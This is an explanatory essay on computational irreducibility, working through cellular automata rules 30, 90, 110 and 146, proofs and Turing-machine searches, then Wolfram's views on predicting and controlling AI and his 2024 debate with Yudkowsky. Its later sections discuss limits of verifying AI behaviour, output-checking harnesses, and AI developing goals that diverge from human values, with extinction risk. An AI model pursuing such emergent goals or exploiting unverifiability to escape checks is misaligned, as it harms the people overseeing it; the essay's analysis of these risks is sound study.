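# Computational irreducibility and the limits of predicting superintelligent systems

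## Computational irreducibility in two cellular automata

A process is computationally irreducible if no method finds its later states with much less computation than running it step by step. If a formula or other shortcut can do so, the process is computationally reducible. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea of irreducibility in the 1980s and made it a central theme of *A New Kind of Science* (2002), a book about what simple programs can do. Wolfram holds that irreducible processes are common in nature as well as in computers, and that someone who knows all the rules of such a process may still be unable to predict what it will do.

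Some writers on artificial intelligence argue from computational irreducibility that nobody can forecast or control a superintelligence, meaning an AI system much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Others argue from it that a superintelligence could not foresee everything either. The strength of these arguments depends on what cannot be predicted, who cannot predict it, and whether safety depends on predicting it. The systems in which Wolfram first noticed irreducibility are a good place to start because they are small enough to work through by hand.

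### Two rules

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update in steps by one fixed rule, where each cell's new state depends only on its own present state and those of its neighbours. In the simplest kind, called elementary, the cells form an endless row, each cell is black or white (1 or 0), and a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours. A rule assigns a new colour to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, and each rule is named after the binary number its eight new colours form. Cook (2017) writes this out for rule 90 in *Sierpinski triangle strikes again*, where the new colours form 01011010, or 90. For rule 30 they form 00011110.

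| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour, rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New colour, rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under rule 90 a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and its own colour makes no difference. Rule 30 is only slightly more involved. If the left neighbour is white, the cell turns black when it or its right neighbour is black; if the left neighbour is black, the cell turns black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting each rule from one black cell in a white row gives these first rows:

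```
step      rule 90       rule 30
 0           1             1
 1          101           111
 2         10001         11001
 3        1010101       1101111
 4       100000001     110010001
```

After a few hundred steps, Rule 90 produces triangles nested inside triangles, called the Sierpiński triangle. Rule 30 produces a triangle with some regular stripes down its left side and what looks like static over most of the rest.

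### The shortcut for rule 90

Pascal's triangle is a table in which each number is the sum of the two above it. Entry k of row t is the binomial coefficient C(t,k), the number of ways to choose k things out of t. The sum of two whole numbers is odd exactly when one is odd and the other even, which is rule 90 with "odd" in place of "black". The pattern is therefore Pascal's triangle with the odd entries coloured black, as Wolfram's note *Pascal's triangle and rule 90* states. With positions counted from the starting cell, and negative to the left, the cell at position 2k − t is black after t steps exactly when C(t,k) is odd. All other cells in the row are white.

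Having a formula does not guarantee a shortcut. C(1,000,000, 500,000) has about 300,000 digits, so calculating it in full would save little work. Wolfram, in *Formulas [and computational irreducibility]*, grants that some formula for the outcome of a cellular automaton can always be constructed, but counts a process as reducible only if the formula is simple and easy to evaluate. Rule 90 has such a formula because one can tell whether C(t,k) is odd without calculating it. The coefficient is odd exactly when, for every 1 in the binary form of k, the binary form of t has a 1 in the same position.

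This follows from the fact that C(t,k) is the coefficient of xᵏ in (1 + x)ᵗ. Squaring 1 + x gives 1 + 2x + x². The middle coefficient is even, so if only odd coefficients matter, the middle term drops out and leaves 1 + x². Squaring again leaves 1 + x⁴, then 1 + x⁸, and so on. For example, t = 13 is 8 + 4 + 1, or 1101 in binary, so the odd coefficients of (1 + x)¹³ are those of (1 + x⁸)(1 + x⁴)(1 + x). Multiplying this out gives only the powers of x whose exponents are sums of some, all or none of 8, 4 and 1, which are 0, 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 12 and 13. Since 5 (0101) is on the list, the cell at position −3 is black after 13 steps. The cell at position −1 is white because 6 (0110) is 4 + 2, and 2 is not part of the sum 8 + 4 + 1. Direct calculation confirms both results, since C(13,5) is 1287, which is odd, and C(13,6) is 1716, which is even.

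For t = 1,000,000, the test compares 20 binary digits of t with 20 of k. Doubling the number of steps adds one digit to the comparison. The binary form of 1,000,000 contains seven 1s, so the row at that step has exactly 2⁷ = 128 black cells in a span of two million. Their positions can be listed without computing any earlier row.

### Rule 30

Nobody has found a shortcut of this kind for rule 30 or proved that none exists. The known way to get a row is to compute all the rows before it. Row t is 2t + 1 cells wide, so a direct simulation to step t updates about t² cells, or about a trillion cells for a million steps.

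Most attention has gone to the centre column, the successive colours of the cell where the pattern began, which start 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) reports that 500,025,038 of the first billion cells are black and 499,974,962 are white. Wolfram ran many statistical tests on the column and found no significant departure from randomness. He also tried, without success, to train a neural network to compute the column with less computation. The column was random enough that Wolfram's program Mathematica used rule 30 to generate random integers until version 6.0, according to MathWorld.

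Part of the difference between the two rules is visible when they are written as arithmetic in which only odd and even matter. If the three cells are p, q and r from left to right, rule 90 is p + r. After two steps, the contributions that pass through the middle cancel, so each cell is the sum of the original cells two places to its left and right. After four steps, it is the sum of the original cells four places away on each side. A million steps can therefore be computed in seven jumps, one for each 1 in the binary form of a million. Rule 30 is p + q + r + qr, and the product qr prevents this cancellation. As far as Wolfram can tell, the expressions for rule 30 keep growing as steps are added. Without the product, the rule would be rule 150, which makes a regular nested pattern and has a shortcut much like that of rule 90.

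The product alone may not explain why rule 30 is hard to predict. Rule 22, under which a cell turns black when exactly one of the three cells is black, contains a product of all three, yet *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves an explicit formula for its growth from one black cell. The paper leaves open whether anything similar holds for rule 30, which lacks rule 22's left-right symmetry.

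There is also some direct evidence against a simple digit test for rule 30. A machine that checks rule 90's condition can read the binary digits of t and k side by side and needs only two states, "no mismatch so far" and "mismatch". *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) uses the first 131,072 cells of rule 30's centre column to show that a machine that reads the step number's binary digits, starting with the least significant, and outputs the centre cell's colour would need at least 8,191 states. A larger machine or a different kind of method might still work.

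Much about rule 30 is still predictable. The outermost cell on each side is black at every step, as one can check from the rule table. Every diagonal parallel to the right edge repeats forever with a period that is a power of 2, though the period can be long. *Rule 30*, on the project site Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, gives a period of 4,194,304 rows for the 54th such diagonal. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves, without simulating infinitely many steps, that no finite set of black starting cells ever leaves the centre column stuck on one colour. The hard part to predict is the colour of a given cell deep inside the pattern at a given late step.

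### The principle and the argument for it

Wolfram included a small picture of rule 30 growing from one cell in a 1983 paper, but he assumed at the time that any randomness in such systems came from random starting rows. His note *My work on cellular automata* dates the change in his thinking to June 1984, when he printed large pictures of several rules and took them on a flight from New York to London. A month or so later, while writing an article for *Scientific American*, he described computational irreducibility for the first time. The physics paper that introduced it, *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), followed within months.

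The background to that paper is Wolfram's view that most of the great successes of theoretical science are savings of computational work. For example, given the formula for the orbit of a single idealised planet, an astronomer can calculate its position on any date without tracing the motion in between. No such saving is available for an irreducible system. According to chapter 12, section 6 of *A New Kind of Science*, any method of predicting such a system needs "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself".

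The argument for the principle rests on universality, an idea from the 1930s. A system is universal if it can carry out any computation when given the right starting state. A laptop is universal in this sense because it can do any job for which someone can write a program, and the program is part of the machine's starting state. A mechanical adding machine is not, because it can only add. Universal systems can simulate one another, so they can all perform the same computations.

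Very simple systems can be universal, including rule 110, another of the 256 elementary rules. The proof builds a known universal system out of the small moving structures in rule 110's patterns. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) reproduces rule 110 using even simpler rules, alternating three of them along the row, each trivial on its own.

Wolfram generalises from such cases to the Principle of Computational Equivalence, the claim that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. In his view, there is "essentially just one highest level of computational sophistication", and a process can reach it however simple its rule and starting state are, so rule 30 grown from a single black cell is meant to qualify.

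From there the book's argument runs as follows.

1. The evolution of a system is a computation, and each step costs some computational effort.
2. Whatever predicts the system, whether a person with a formula or a machine, is also carrying out a computation.
3. To predict in general, the predictor has to outrun the system, and for that Wolfram thinks its computations must be more sophisticated than the system's.
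4. By the Principle of Computational Equivalence they are not, unless the system's behaviour is obviously simple.
5. So for most systems with complex behaviour there is no general shortcut.

The conclusion does not cover repetitive and nested patterns, which Wolfram says are always reducible. Rule 90 produces a nested pattern, so its reducibility is consistent with this claim. Wolfram also reports one class of systems that look complex but are reducible, and he suspects such systems are very rare.

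The 1985 version of the argument assumed less. Wolfram reasoned that a computer is a physical system and can determine the outcome of its own evolution only by following it through, so any physical system that can act as a computer is irreducible. He wrote that chaotic-looking automata "may not be universal computers", but he expected most of them to be irreducible anyway. By 2002 he had introduced the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which implies that nearly all of them are universal, so the argument is now about as strong as that principle.

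The third step is the weakest part of the argument. Universality defines sophistication by which computations a system can perform, but whether one system can outrun another depends on how many steps those computations take. Two equally sophisticated systems can need very different numbers of steps for the same computation. Wolfram acknowledged in 2019 that the universality of a rule implies nothing about a particular starting state or about how long a particular result takes to compute. For example, Rule 110 is universal, but if it starts from an all-white row, it stays white forever.

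Irreducibility also concerns the number of steps in a computation, not the time they take. A fast computer will reach step 1,000,000 of rule 30 well before a slow one, and someone watching the slow one could fairly call the fast one's result a prediction. But the fast computer has still gone through all the steps. The principle rules out only skipping most of them, and if it is right, no predictor can do that, however clever.

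### Chance and chaos

Rule 30's centre column is deterministic, although it looks like a record of coin tosses. Anyone who starts from one black cell and applies the rule correctly gets the same column. The current row and the rule determine the colour of every later cell, whereas even complete knowledge of a truly random process's present state would leave its next outcome open. The difficulty lies in working out what those colours are.

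Chaos resembles irreducibility more closely and is more often confused with it. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences in the starting state grow until they dominate, so forecasts fail because nobody knows the starting state exactly. Wolfram presents irreducibility as the more basic obstacle because it remains even when the forecaster has complete information. He also points out in his historical note on computational irreducibility that chaos need not rule out a formula for the system's behavior.

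Rule 90 shows that a system can be sensitive to its starting conditions and still be predictable by a shortcut. If one cell in an arbitrary starting row is flipped, the cells that change form exactly the nested triangle that grows from a single black cell. The effect therefore spreads one cell further to each side at every step and never dies out. Yet the colour of any cell after 1,000,000 steps depends on just 128 cells of the starting row, and it is black if an odd number of those are black. An observer who reads all 128 correctly can find the colour almost at once, though misreading a single one gives the wrong answer. When rule 30 starts from one black cell, there is no uncertainty about the starting row, but the only known way to find the answer is still to run the rule.

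## How much of the principle has been proved

Computer scientists have proved that no single method can predict every program much faster than running it, but nobody has proved that rule 30 in particular lacks a shortcut. The case for irreducibility in particular systems rests on partial theorems, exhaustive searches of very small programs, and the fact that everyone who has looked for a shortcut has failed to find one.

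### No shortcut for every program

Suppose someone had a general predictor, a program that takes any other program, an input for it and a number t, and finds in far fewer than t steps whether that program answers yes within its first t steps. One could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses the predictor to find whether that program answers yes within t steps when given its own text, and gives the opposite answer. Because the predictor is fast, the contrary program finishes within t steps. When the contrary program is given its own text, its answer is therefore the opposite of the prediction, so no such predictor can exist.

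The time hierarchy theorem shows that programs with more running time can solve problems that programs with less cannot. For example, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) note in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that a program can compute some functions in about n²(log n)² steps on an input of length n, but no program can compute them in about n² steps. They infer that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of about (log n)², because a method that predicted it faster than that would do the same for every program it can run, which the theorem rules out.

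A given program may still have a shortcut, as rule 90 does. The problems that the theorem proves hard are artificial, because the proof builds them out of contrary programs.

The argument does apply to rule 110, because rule 110 is universal. The original proof of universality left a gap, since it made rule 110 run exponentially slower than the machine it was simulating. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed that slowdown in 2006 and proved that predicting a cell's colour after t steps from a given starting row is P-complete. An ordinary simulation makes this prediction in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of t and the length of the row. P-completeness means that every other problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into this one with little computation. If many processors running in parallel could predict rule 110 in a time that grew only like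 a power of log t, they could solve all of those problems similarly fast. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible.

Neary and Woods's simulation also has a consequence that isn't subject to this doubt. Rule 110 has no shortcut that works for every starting row with a finite description and finds cells about as fast as the digit test does for rule 90, because the contrary program could defeat any method that fast. Particular rows can still be easy, as the all-white row is, and smaller speedups, such as t^1.5 operations instead of t², remain possible.

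### Defining irreducibility

Reviewers complained that *A New Kind of Science* lacked rigour. In a 2002 review, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used standard techniques of theoretical computer science to answer some of the book's questions about hard computations. The mathematician Lawrence Gray objected in 2003 that the book's central ideas lacked precise definitions.

Irreducibility is harder to define than it looks. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the obvious definition, that one can reach step n only by going through steps 1 to n − 1, is too strict. For example, a method could compute every row of rule 30 with black and white swapped, then swap them back at the end. This method would not be a shortcut, even though it never produces rule 30's own intermediate rows.

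The definition of irreducibility allows a machine to compute the intermediate states in a different form. It treats a process as a function f, where f(n) is the state after n steps. An enumerating machine for f writes out f(1), f(2) and so on in order until it reaches f(n). An approximation to that machine writes other results in their place. A fixed program can convert each result into the corresponding f(i) in about the average time the fastest enumerating machine spends per step. The function is irreducible if every machine that computes it runs such an approximation and then converts the last result into f(n).

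It follows that no machine can compute an irreducible function more than a constant factor faster than the best enumerating machine. The constant factor has to be allowed because, by a standard theorem, one can redesign a Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, to run a hundred or a thousand times faster, apart from the time it needs to read its input. The redesigned machine packs many symbols into one but doesn't skip any of the computation.

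A function can be slow to compute without being irreducible in this sense, because the definition also requires a computation to go through the earlier values or something close to them. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) illustrates the difference with the factorial n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Computing it seems to take about n operations, but multiplying the numbers in a different order can avoid producing most of the smaller factorials. So even a proof that rule 30 takes n² operations would not show that it meets the definition.

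No function is known to be irreducible in this sense. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, names rule 110 as a candidate and calls the existence of any such function an open mathematical problem.

Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) argue in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* that standard complexity measures miss irreducibility, because they describe how running time grows with the length of the input, and a computation from one fixed starting state has no input to lengthen. This is one response to critics such as Aaronson and Gray, though the paper was not replying to them. The point about input holds for a single result, but irreducibility has little meaning there either, since, as Zwirn and Delahaye observe, the fastest program for any one finite answer simply prints it. For rule 30 grown from one black cell, one can treat the step number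 as the input, and how the work grows with that number is an ordinary question in complexity theory.

### The rule 30 prizes

Wolfram himself has put the question in that form. In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for the answers to three problems about rule 30's centre column:

1. Does the column never settle into a repeating cycle?
2. Are black and white equally common in the long run?
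3. Does finding the colour of cell n take at least about n units of computation?

The first of the three problems was still open in October 2026, according to *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler*. The September 2026 results in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* do not settle any of them.

Most of the progress has been on the first problem. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns can both end up repeating. Her proof uses the fact that two neighbouring columns determine the column to their left, then the next one, and so on. If the two columns repeated with some period, every column to their left would repeat with that period too. But the pattern takes time to spread, so a column far enough to the left stays white for longer than the period and then turns black, which contradicts this. Nobody has made the argument work from one column alone. *Finite Configurations Cannot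 Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* proves that a column cannot get stuck on one colour, but the next simplest case, a column that ends up alternating between black and white, remains open.

Running rule 30 for longer cannot show whether its centre column ever starts to repeat. The column shows no repetition in its first billion cells, but such evidence can mislead. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays a single colour for at least a million.

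The third problem is the closest to irreducibility. Direct simulation takes about n² cell updates, while the only obvious lower bound is about log n, the work of reading the digits of n. Wolfram expects that someone could improve on n², and calls the choice of n as the threshold somewhat arbitrary. A method that needed only n operations would be a clear shortcut over direct simulation, yet the answer to the third problem could still be yes. A proof could therefore win the prize even if rule 30 were highly reducible.

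### Searching every small machine

In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (January 2026), Wolfram tried a different way of getting lower bounds. Running every program of a given size and comparing their speeds shows directly which functions no program of that size computes quickly.

The programs were Turing machines, each with a head that moves along a tape of black and white cells. At each step, the head's state and the colour of the cell under it determine the cell's new colour, the head's next state, and whether the head moves left or right. Two states and two colours give four combinations, each with eight possible responses, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 machines. Wolfram wrote a number on the tape in binary, ran each machine until its head passed the right-hand end, and read the number left on the tape.

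Of the 4,096 two-state machines, 2,017 stop for every input, and together they compute 189 different functions. For eight of those functions, every machine in this class that computes the function provably needs at least about 2n² steps in the worst case, where n is the number of binary digits in the input.

The search also shows why slow running is not a sign of irreducibility. Machine 378 returns every input unchanged after a long count, which takes up to 2ⁿ⁺² − 3 steps for an n-digit binary number. For 127, which has seven binary digits, it takes 509 steps. Another two-state machine gives the same result in one step.

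There are 2,985,984 machines with three states. By Wolfram's count, they compute about 18,000 functions, and about 13,000 of the machines compute a function that no other three-state machine computes, apart from trivial variants. The running time of such a machine is therefore a lower bound for computing its function with three states, and for some of these machines it grows exponentially. These counts are less certain than those for two-state machines, because a machine can halt on many inputs in a row and then run forever on the next. For example, one machine halts on every input up to 41 but runs forever on 42.

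A larger machine may be faster, and Wolfram tested this on some of the hardest cases. Machine 1342057 computes a very simple function: the difference between output and input follows a repeating cycle of 16 numbers. It takes exponential time, and no other three-state machine computes the function faster. Among the 4,294,967,296 machines with four states, 2,220 compute the same function, and one of them needs only seven steps even for long inputs, so the exponential lower bound does not hold once machines are allowed one more state.

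The evidence for irreducibility is stronger for machine 600720. On input 34 it runs for 315,391 steps and leaves a string of 1,148 ones on the tape. Wolfram found 1,602 four-state machines that compute the same function, and none is substantially faster, though machines with five or more states might be. He expects that as machines grow, more and more functions will have no significant speed-up, but a search of small machines cannot prove that.

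The number of steps a computation needs depends on the kind of machine as well as its size. Zwirn and Delahaye note that checking whether a string of length n reads the same in both directions takes about n² steps on a machine with one tape, but only about n on a machine with two. All of Wolfram's machines have one tape, so some of his quadratic lower bounds may reflect the time the head spends moving back and forth.

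### What a failed search is worth

Nobody has proved that rule 30 is irreducible, so the argument that it is relies heavily on nobody having found a shortcut. Similar arguments have failed before. Wolfram recounts that until the 1990s, people assumed nobody could compute the nth digit of π without computing all the earlier ones. In 1995, Simon Plouffe found a method that doesn't need the earlier digits, although it still takes at least about n operations.

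A far more prominent example came in October 2026 and concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition involves three variables and holds if at least one of them has the value specified for it. The task is to satisfy all the conditions at once. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods reduced the 2 to a smaller number, but their running time still grew exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, was that every method would need at least about cⁿ steps, for some fixed c greater than 1.

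The hypothesis is false, as Lance Fortnow reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (2026), a 28 October post on his and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity*. An OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time, according to Aaronson (2026) in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). For any c greater than 1, that is less than cⁿ once n is large enough.

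Computer scientists had studied 3-SAT intensively for decades, and many trusted the hypothesis enough to base other results on it. Rule 30 has received much less attention, so the lack of a known shortcut for it is weaker evidence than the lack of a fast 3-SAT algorithm was.

However, the refutation does not count against the principle itself. 3-SAT is a search problem, difficult because a solution must be found among exponentially many candidates. Irreducibility concerns following a single process forward from a known start, which already takes only about n² updates for rule 30. The new algorithm does not provide a way to skip those updates.

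### Predicting with less detail

Even if no shortcut gives the colour of every cell, one may exist for a coarse-graining, which describes a system by groups of cells or averages instead of every detail. In papers of 2004 and 2006, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for exact coarse-grainings of the elementary cellular automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single cell according to a fixed translation. They then looked for a new rule that, in one step on the translated row, gave the same result as running the original automaton for N steps and then translating.

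Rule 146 is an example. Under it, a cell turns black if all three cells in its neighbourhood are black, or if it is white and exactly one of its neighbours is black. From a random starting row, it produces a disordered pattern. We can divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block black only if all three of its cells are black. Checking each case shows that three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row on the step before, which can come only from seven, which can come only from nine. So a block is black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, one of the simplest rules, taking one step for every three steps of rule 146. The match is exact for every starting row and any number of these larger steps.

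Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. These include rule 110, which is universal, so universality does not prevent this kind of prediction. The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their versions with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. Zenil and colleagues think the approach reveals little about rule 30 and may at most predict it a few steps ahead. However, Israeli and Goldenfeld could search only small blocks, and larger ones might still work.

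The forecast loses the small-scale detail, as Zwirn notes, and that can be nearly everything. Under rule 128, a run of black blocks loses one block from each end at every step. Any given block will therefore turn white and stay white, unless the starting row of rule 146 contains an endless run of black cells on one side. This forecast is correct, but it means only that the block will no longer be solid black. The individual cells go on changing in a disordered way.

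## Wolfram on AI and the 2024 debate with Yudkowsky

Wolfram concludes from irreducibility that people will never foresee everything a powerful AI does, and that the AI will not foresee everything in the world either, because it faces the same limit. In November 2024 he spent more than four hours discussing AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who argues that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence.

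### Surprise as the price of power

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Wolfram considered whether rules could ensure that an AI never does anything bad. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) argues that if the AI's computations are irreducible, nobody can work out everything the rules will lead to, so there will always be a "possibility of surprise". He says the only systematic way to remove that possibility is to make the system reducible, which would prevent it from using "the full power of computation".

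Wolfram thinks computational irreducibility limits all the usual ways of checking a machine. Someone who looks inside can follow a few steps, but may have to follow all of them to explain the result. Tests cover only the cases someone thought to try, so nobody would know how an AI would respond to an unprecedented kind of earthquake until one happened. An AI trained on examples still has to extrapolate to cases they don't cover. He also thinks nobody can prove that an AI will never do anything "crazy", for any realistic definition of the word, though he adds that nobody can prove this about human leaders either.

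Wolfram wants people to write a constitution for AIs, though he expects it to have consequences they dislike. People amend their laws when new cases come up, but AIs that ran everything by a fixed constitution would have no way to recognise an unwelcome result as a bug. If the constitution could revise itself, nobody could predict whether the revisions would be good. He expects people to live with AIs much as they live with the weather, and to build a civilisation that can withstand the occasional AI equivalent of a hurricane.

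Making a system predictable in some respects need not make it less powerful. Suppose a program runs rule 30 for a million steps and then prints the colour of the centre cell as 0 or 1. Nobody knows a shortcut to that digit, but anyone who reads the program can be certain that it will print only one digit and will not delete any files, because it contains no instruction that could. This guarantee does not limit the computation. Wolfram allows for such cases, which he calls pockets of reducibility, meaning aspects of an irreducible process that a shortcut can predict. The loss of power he describes therefore comes from removing every surprise, and ruling out one particular kind may reduce a system's power much less. However, "never harms anyone" is far harder to define and check than "prints one digit".

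In a 2026 question session, Wolfram said he suspects there is "quite a cliff" between the properties of ordinary software that people can verify and those they have no hope of verifying. For example, a compiler can often prove that a function will return only lists of whole numbers. Whether those numbers will all be prime can be undecidable, which means that no single program can answer the question correctly in every case. Engineers verify parts of microprocessors and communication protocols, but he said nobody had seriously verified the core operations of any realistic cryptocurrency.

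How far the argument applies to present AI depends on how much irreducible computation these systems do, and Wolfram seems to have changed his mind about that. In 2023 he wrote that data passes through a neural network like ChatGPT's only once for each piece of output, which makes the computation too shallow to be irreducible. Feeding the text back in might make the whole system universal in a formal sense, but he thought that in practice ChatGPT did almost entirely shallow computation. In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), he said he had "pretty good evidence" that large language models (LLMs) work largely by putting together lumps of irreducible computation, so there is often no explanation people could understand for why a model gave a particular answer. He advised building a "harness" around the model that checks its output and makes it try again.

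He also described a more practical version of the trade-off, in which a system that does more irreducible computation is harder to train. Training requires some idea of how an adjustment will change the system's behavior, and irreducible computation makes that change harder to predict.

### What an AI cannot foresee

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, published in March 2024, Wolfram answered his title question "inevitably and firmly no". His 2002 argument against general shortcuts applies to an AI as much as to a person. To take such shortcuts in general, the AI would have to be "infinitely smarter" than the system it studies. But he expects AI to find pockets of reducibility that people have missed. Northeastern University's *Stephen Wolfram Shares His Vision for Humanity’s AI Future* gives protein folding as a possible example. It also quotes his guess that AI prediction in science will be "somewhat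 successful" and his description of irreducibility as "a monster at the gate".

Wolfram tested the idea on a cellular automaton whose patterns mix simple and complicated regions. He trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters to continue 32 million patterns, each 64 cells wide, from their top halves. The network was mostly right where the behaviour was simple. In complicated regions it was often roughly right but missed the details, and its predictions got worse after a small error. More training helped, though he doubted that it would help much further.

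This experiment supports the argument only weakly. As Wolfram notes, an AI that simply ran the rule would have got every cell right, so the experiment tested whether the network could find a shortcut. The network could have failed because no shortcut exists or because the training did not find one. Training the same network on rule 90, which does have a shortcut, from disordered starting rows would help distinguish between these explanations.

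Wolfram also considers whether people only ever want to know about reducible things. He answers that scientists often have to study questions that arise from nature, including some about irreducible processes. He is less definite about mathematics, where people have more choice about what to study. The mathematics they choose may lie entirely in pockets of reducibility, but he thinks mathematics is hard because they keep meeting problems where they actually have to compute. He wrote that neural networks are not good at this kind of work, at least without other software.

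### AI's results in mathematics

In the October 2025 session Wolfram was confident that no breakthrough would let AI immediately do "all of math and science", and he called irreducibility "the main thing that gets in the way". When a viewer asked whether he had seen any new AI-generated mathematics that worked, he said "not really", with one qualification. He had given an LLM 100 sequences of whole numbers from his own research, and it had found formulas for two that his other tools had failed to solve. He suspected it had taken the formulas from a published paper. He had also asked LLMs to help explain a long proof about the axioms of logic, which his software had found in 2000, and he called that attempt a flop.

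In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) recalls telling audiences as late as January 2026 that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. By November it had "suddenly" become very good at proving theorems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), the formal version is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

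Wolfram had already responded to the year's earlier results in *What’s the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (2026), where he calls AI "unquestionably useful". He values it most for drawing on the ideas in millions of papers and noticing when results from different places fit together. He thinks mathematicians are still needed because great mathematics depends above all on the questions people choose to ask. In his 2026 question session, he compared AI proofs to a path across lily pads, where each pad is a fact from a different paper.

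None of this contradicts irreducibility, because a proof can be a shortcut. The Riemann hypothesis is about infinitely many cases, so nobody could have established it by checking them one at a time, but a finite proof covers them all. In Wolfram's terms, Alpöge and Claude found a pocket of reducibility, something he had said AI might help with. A series of shortcuts for rule 30 and other automata that look equally complex, for example, would be a problem for the principle. Wolfram Science's *Implications for the Future of Mathematics* similarly separates mathematics from the study of "raw computation", where Wolfram sees irreducibility "at almost every turn".

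The results do count against the forecast that Wolfram based on the principle. In 2025 he was pessimistic about what AI companies were doing in mathematics, and within 13 months AI had helped to prove one of the field's most famous conjectures. The possibility he raised in 2024, that the mathematics people care about lies mostly in reducible pockets, now looks considerably more likely. The principle implies that some questions have no shortcut and others do, but it doesn't show which are which, so anyone who argues from irreducibility that AI will never manage a particular task has to show first that the task has no shortcut.

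### Four hours on Machine Learning Street Talk

Wolfram and Yudkowsky spoke on the AI podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in a 4-hour, 18-minute episode dated 11 November 2024. According to the show's summary in *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), the discussion centred on Yudkowsky's argument that advanced AI endangers humanity, mainly because alignment, making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, is difficult, and because goals may emerge that diverge from human values. Wolfram acknowledged potential risks but, according to the summary, took a more measured approach.

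The chapter list of *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* includes about three and a half minutes on irreducibility and probabilistic prediction, starting at 1:44:47. The next 21 minutes are about whether to explain an AI's behaviour by its goals or its mechanism. Safety and predictability in complex systems come up at 2:29:52, and goals become the main subject at 2:50:30. Later chapters, according to Machine Learning Street Talk, cover the danger to people from a system optimising for some goal, goals that emerge during an AI's development, and, from 3:34:00, the risk of extinction from AIs whose goals change.

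Knowing a system's goal can make its behavior predictable even when its mechanism is unknown. Someone who knows that a thermostat is set to keep a room at 20 degrees can predict the temperature without knowing anything about the wiring. This works only if the heater is powerful enough to warm the room and the thermostat really is set to 20. A forecast based on an AI's goals needs similar assumptions about what the AI can do and what it is aiming for.

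One listener, who thinks that powerful AI "will kill us all", wrote in *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* that the first hour was very frustrating because Wolfram kept raising objections that Yudkowsky had written about at length years earlier. The listener thought Wolfram's questions became relevant in the second hour. Wolfram had suggested that small accidental quirks in machine learning algorithms could lead to undesired behaviour later, which the listener considered a real issue. This is close to Yudkowsky's concern about emergent goals.

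In *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), a blogger calls the conversation long and rambling and hesitates to recommend all of it. The blogger had expected Wolfram and Yudkowsky to talk past each other. The blogger thought they sometimes did, but that they worked hard to understand each other whenever it happened. In the blogger's view, they "find one another" by the fourth hour, in the sections about goals and risk.

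### Predicting the winner of a chess game

Yudkowsky predicts where advanced AI would lead without predicting the steps it would take. Chess players routinely make forecasts of this kind, which suggests that irreducibility doesn't rule them out.

Chess players have Elo ratings, which are calculated from the results of their past games. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a difference of 800 points, this is 1/(1 + 10^(−2)), or about 0.99, so the weaker player can expect to score about one point over 100 games.

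The weaker player can make this forecast from the two ratings alone, without looking at a position or being able to predict the stronger player's moves. Someone who could always predict those moves could also play them, and would then be just as strong. The coarse-grained forecast for rule 146 also leaves out most of the detail, but this one keeps who wins, which is what the players care about most.

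Wolfram can accept all this. The game's result is a pocket of reducibility, and an expected score of 0.99 is not a guarantee. He denies that anyone can be certain what a powerful AI will do, but that is compatible with confident forecasts. The example counters a stronger claim that people sometimes base on irreducibility, that nobody can say anything about how a conflict with a superintelligence would end because nobody can predict what it will do.

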